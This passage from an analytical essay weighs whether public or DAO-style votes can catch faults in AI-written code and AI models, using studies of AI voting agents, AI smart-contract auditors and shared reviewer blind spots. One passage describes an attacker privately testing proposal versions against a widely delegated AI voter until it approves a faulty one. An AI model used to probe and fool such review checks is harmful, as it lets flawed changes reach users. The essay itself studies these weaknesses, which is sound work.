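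Standing to lose money does not make voters careful, as Compound's token holders showed when they unanimously approved a faulty reward upgrade. Public votes on AI would probably give individuals even less reason to study a change, because the harm from a bad model could be spread across millions of people who each lose only a little. Giving each person one vote would stop an attacker from buying a majority on an exchange, but it would also mean that no large holder has enough at stake to pay for an audit.

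### An AI agent that votes like the majority

If voters have too little time or skill to read a change, an AI model could read it for them. The largest test of AI voting in DAOs is by Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-AI*, who built an agent and ran it on 3,383 past proposals from Aave, Uniswap, Lido, Arbitrum and four other projects. The agent gathered four kinds of information:

- the text of the proposal and the votes on it, from Snapshot;
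- the forum discussion, with a score for how favorable it was;
- how support for each option changed during the vote;
- movements in the token's price and the project's deposits around the time of the vote.

It passed all this to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, with instructions to choose the option that would most help the project's long-term growth. The inputs did not include the code that a proposal would run.

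The agent chose the winning option 92.5% of the time, while regular voters did so 76.6% of the time on average. It still matched 91.7% of outcomes when given only what was available at the start of each vote, such as the proposal's text and its author's reputation, so it wasn't just copying the running tally.

But most of these outcomes were easy to predict, since the winning option received 94% of the voting power on average. On the 156 proposals where no option won more than 60%, the agent matched only 54.2% of results. It matched 58.1% of the close votes with two options, which is not much better than a coin toss. Token prices rose after roughly half of the agent's choices, and about as often after the options the DAOs had adopted. Capponi and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's choices were economically sound, but a token's price rises about half the time anyway.

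Agreement with past votes is a poor measure of whether an agent catches faults. An agent that found the bug in Compound's reward upgrade and voted no would have counted as wrong, because every vote cast was in favor. Take the earlier invented example, in which 500 of 10,000 proposals are faulty and voters approve 9,405 sound ones and 485 faulty ones:

| Agent | Agreement with the voters | Faulty proposals rejected |
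|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 98.9% | 0 of 500 |
| Judges every proposal correctly | 94.2% | 500 of 500 |

A developer who selected agents by their agreement with past votes would choose the one that approves everything.

*QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) proposes moving DAOs from human decisions to AI ones in stages. It cites another team's system whose recommendations matched about 97% of past human decisions and which raised turnout by about 40% in simulations. The turnout figure has the same weakness, because more people voting on the advice of one system would not add more independent judgments.

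There is little evidence yet from AI delegates that cast real votes. Capponi and colleagues mention a 2024 proposal for personalized voting agents at Arbitrum, a blockchain built on Ethereum, but their own agent voted only in simulation. Xia and colleagues found isolated studies of AI in blockchain governance and no common framework for its security. If thousands of holders let the same model vote for them, they may all make the same mistake, and an attacker could privately test versions of a proposal on that model until it approved one.

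### AI reviewers on code with known faults

A better test is to give an AI reviewer code with known faults and count how many it finds. Dedaub did this in 2026 with eight audits that its staff had completed before they used AI. The auditors had reported 61 serious bugs. Dedaub gave AI agents the same code without the reports, using set-ups that ranged from a single short request to elaborate systems that try to prove each bug before reporting it.

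On the six audits of code in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, the typical agent found 45% of the 22 serious bugs, up from 23% in June. By autumn, a plain request to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra beat the elaborate systems of four months earlier. Across all eight audits, the agents together found 6 of the 8 critical bugs and 11 of the 14 high-severity ones, but only 15 of the 39 medium-severity ones.

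Dedaub sells audits, so it has an interest in showing that human auditors are still necessary. But it also reported that the agents found 16 serious bugs its own auditors had missed, two of them high severity.

An earlier test used more code but older models. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested 26 set-ups on a benchmark that OpenAI and two partners had built from 120 faults in past audit contests. The best set-up found 47.5% of the faults. Because the models might have seen those faults during training, the paper also used 22 thefts that took place after the models' release. The best agent identified up to 65% of the faults behind these thefts, but no agent carried out a complete theft. OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four faults labelled high severity in the benchmark cannot be exploited in practice, so a reviewer that left them out may have been right.

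AI review is cheap enough to use on large changes. Mansouri puts the cost per 10,000 lines at $13 to $22 for a single request and about $756 for Dedaub's most thorough system. If Bun's code cost the same to review, one pass over the million new lines would cost $1,300 to $2,200, which a group of voters could easily share, or about $76,000 with Dedaub's system.

Voters would then have to interpret the results. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo had three models examine the same three software projects. The models produced 446 findings, which fell to 121 after Echo removed repeats and false alarms. The models rated 45% of the findings as high or critical, but only 26% kept that rating after checks. In one case, one model rated an issue critical, another rated it high, and the third classified it as documented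 behavior. Tests showed the issue was minor. A lay voter given three such answers cannot tell which is right unless someone demonstrates the fault.

### Reviewers who miss the same faults

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they always miss the same faults, both will miss 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Real reviewers usually fall somewhere between. Suppose that 8% of all faults are impossible for any reviewer to see, perhaps because the code doesn't contain the necessary information, and that reviewers miss the rest independently:

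| Number of reviewers | All miss a fault, if errors are independent | All miss a fault, if 8% are invisible to everyone | All miss a fault, if errors coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | about 8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | about 8% | 10% |

When faults are invisible to reviewers, a third reviewer adds almost nothing, but one with different information could help much more. At Juno, someone who had the correct address could have caught the wrong one in the upgrade, even if ten reviewers who saw only the code had all missed it.

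In Echo's study, only one of the 121 issues turned up in all three AI models' results, and 100 turned up in just one model's. This small overlap is a reason for concern, because reviewers who keep finding different problems have probably not found most of them. It does not show that the models have few blind spots in common, because Echo had no independent list of faults and so could not count the ones that every model missed.

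Dedaub did have such a list, and it shows that the agents missed many of the same bugs. Five independent agents that each found 45% of bugs would together miss about 5%, or roughly one of the 22 in the Solidity audits. Dedaub's agents all missed the same six. Over the eight audits, they all missed the same 29 of 61 bugs, including two critical ones. According to Mansouri, the bugs that AI still misses tend to involve a project's business logic, accounting or specification. A reviewer has to know what the project is supposed to do to recognize such a bug.

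The same data give a rough estimate of how many bugs both the auditors and the AI agents missed. The agents found about 52% of the bugs the auditors reported. If they were equally good at finding bugs the auditors overlooked, their 16 new ones would be 52% of about 31, leaving about 15 that nobody has found. The number would be higher if people and AI models tend to overlook the same bugs. It would also change if Dedaub had examined more than each agent's ten most severe findings per audit.

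An AI reviewer from the same family as the AI author is especially likely to share its gaps in knowledge. Bun's reviewers could not see the author's reasoning, so they were less likely to accept its justifications. But they were all Claude, and most of the faults that survived review came from code that looks identical in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step ran in the developers' test version but was missing from the version for users. People comparing the two languages could miss this too. Running the finished version is a better way to catch such faults than reading the code again.

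### Votes on values and votes on models

In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic turned the popular suggestions into a set of principles and trained a model on them. Participants needed no technical skill to judge the suggestions, which were in ordinary language. They did not vote on the training method or on whether to release the model.

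A principle is to a model roughly what a proposal's description is to its payload. Suppose voters approve the rule "Give balanced answers on political questions." The developer then decides what counts as balanced, trains the model and tests it, and the model may still favor one side. A vote on principles could help win approval for a model voters have not yet seen, as the Cosmos Hub's vote on the idea of liquid staking may have helped win approval for the code. As a remedy, voters could also approve sample questions and a standard for acceptable answers before the developer trains the model. Someone other than the developer could then report how often the model met the standard.

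Other proposals would put AI systems under continuing votes. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues, 2026) outlines how DAOs could govern AI models and robots, along with the energy, sensors and computers they use. The proposed system does not yet exist. The researchers recognize that optimistic approval, which several DAOs use to reduce voters' work, increases the risk that contentious proposals get too little scrutiny.

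Jansen and Verdot's plan could separate values from technical questions. Members of a DAO choose criteria, such as growth or security, and give each one a weight. People or AI agents then score each option on every criterion. Token holders could set the weights and leave the security score to specialists.

However, a simple weighted average would be dangerous for upgrades. If growth and security each count for half, an upgrade that scores 10 out of 10 for growth and 2 for security gets 6 overall and might pass. A serious security fault should block a change no matter how attractive its goal is, so security needs a minimum score as well as a weight. Holders can decide where to set the minimum, but they depend on the specialists to score security honestly.

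### The case for asking the public

The best argument for public approval holds even if voters cannot find bugs. People who live with the effects of an AI system have a claim to be asked about its purpose, even if they own no part of the company that makes it. Balietti and colleagues warn that AI systems' decisions are hard to inspect and cannot be attributed to any accountable person or organization. They also argue that institutions that make decisions in private learn less from outsiders and take more risks. A public vote obliges a developer to explain a change before making it.

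The notice period before a vote may be worth more than the vote itself. A developer has to publish a proposal first, which gives outsiders a chance to notice what the proposers missed, as an outsider did at the Cosmos Hub. For an AI model, the equivalent would be to publish test results early enough for outside researchers to repeat the tests. This benefit does not depend on high turnout or well-informed voters, but a compulsory period of public comment would provide the same benefit without a vote.

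The public can stop a change that benefits the developer at its expense only if it has a vote or some other power to refuse. Suppose a company wants its AI assistant to recommend products from firms that pay for it. Users can understand that without seeing any code, and they have good reason to object. They can also refuse a change because it has not been independently reviewed, which doesn't require them to judge the code.

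### The case against

The main danger is that a vote makes people less careful. Suppose a developer's own checks catch 90% of faulty changes, but the developer relaxes because the public will also approve each change, and the checks then catch only 80%. If voters reject 3% of the remaining faulty changes, as in the earlier example, about 19% reach users, compared with 10% without the vote. Voters would have to reject half of the remaining faulty changes just to get back to 10%.

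Nobody has measured how much developers relax when a vote follows, but it seems to vary among DAOs. OP Labs declined to wait for an outside audit before two of Optimism's votes, while Euler paid for 45 audits of its second version. A vote can mislead the public even if the developer stays careful. When 99% of voters approve an upgrade, an ordinary user may assume that many people have checked it. Peng and colleagues warn that AI reviews can similarly give developers a false sense of security when more than half of the faults go undetected.

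Public approval can also make it less clear who is responsible for a fault. After Moonwell's loss, critics argued over whether to blame Claude, the developer or the reviewers. Xia and colleagues point out, however, that Moonwell's post-mortem did not attribute the error to AI-written code. If users had approved a harmful AI model, the company could blame them too. Voters rarely have the information or the money to take responsibility for a technical fault, and an AI model has no money. By contrast, the auditor Sherlock accepted part of the cost of the fault it had missed at Euler.

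Defenders of public votes can answer that a company could take responsibility for the technical claims and ask the public only about the goal. On the ballot for a new model, the company might vouch for the safety tests, name the outside group that repeated them, and ask whether the model should be allowed to give medical advice. If the tests turned out to be wrong, the company could not use the vote as an excuse. This answer works only if the company faces some penalty for false statements and voters notice when no outside group is named.
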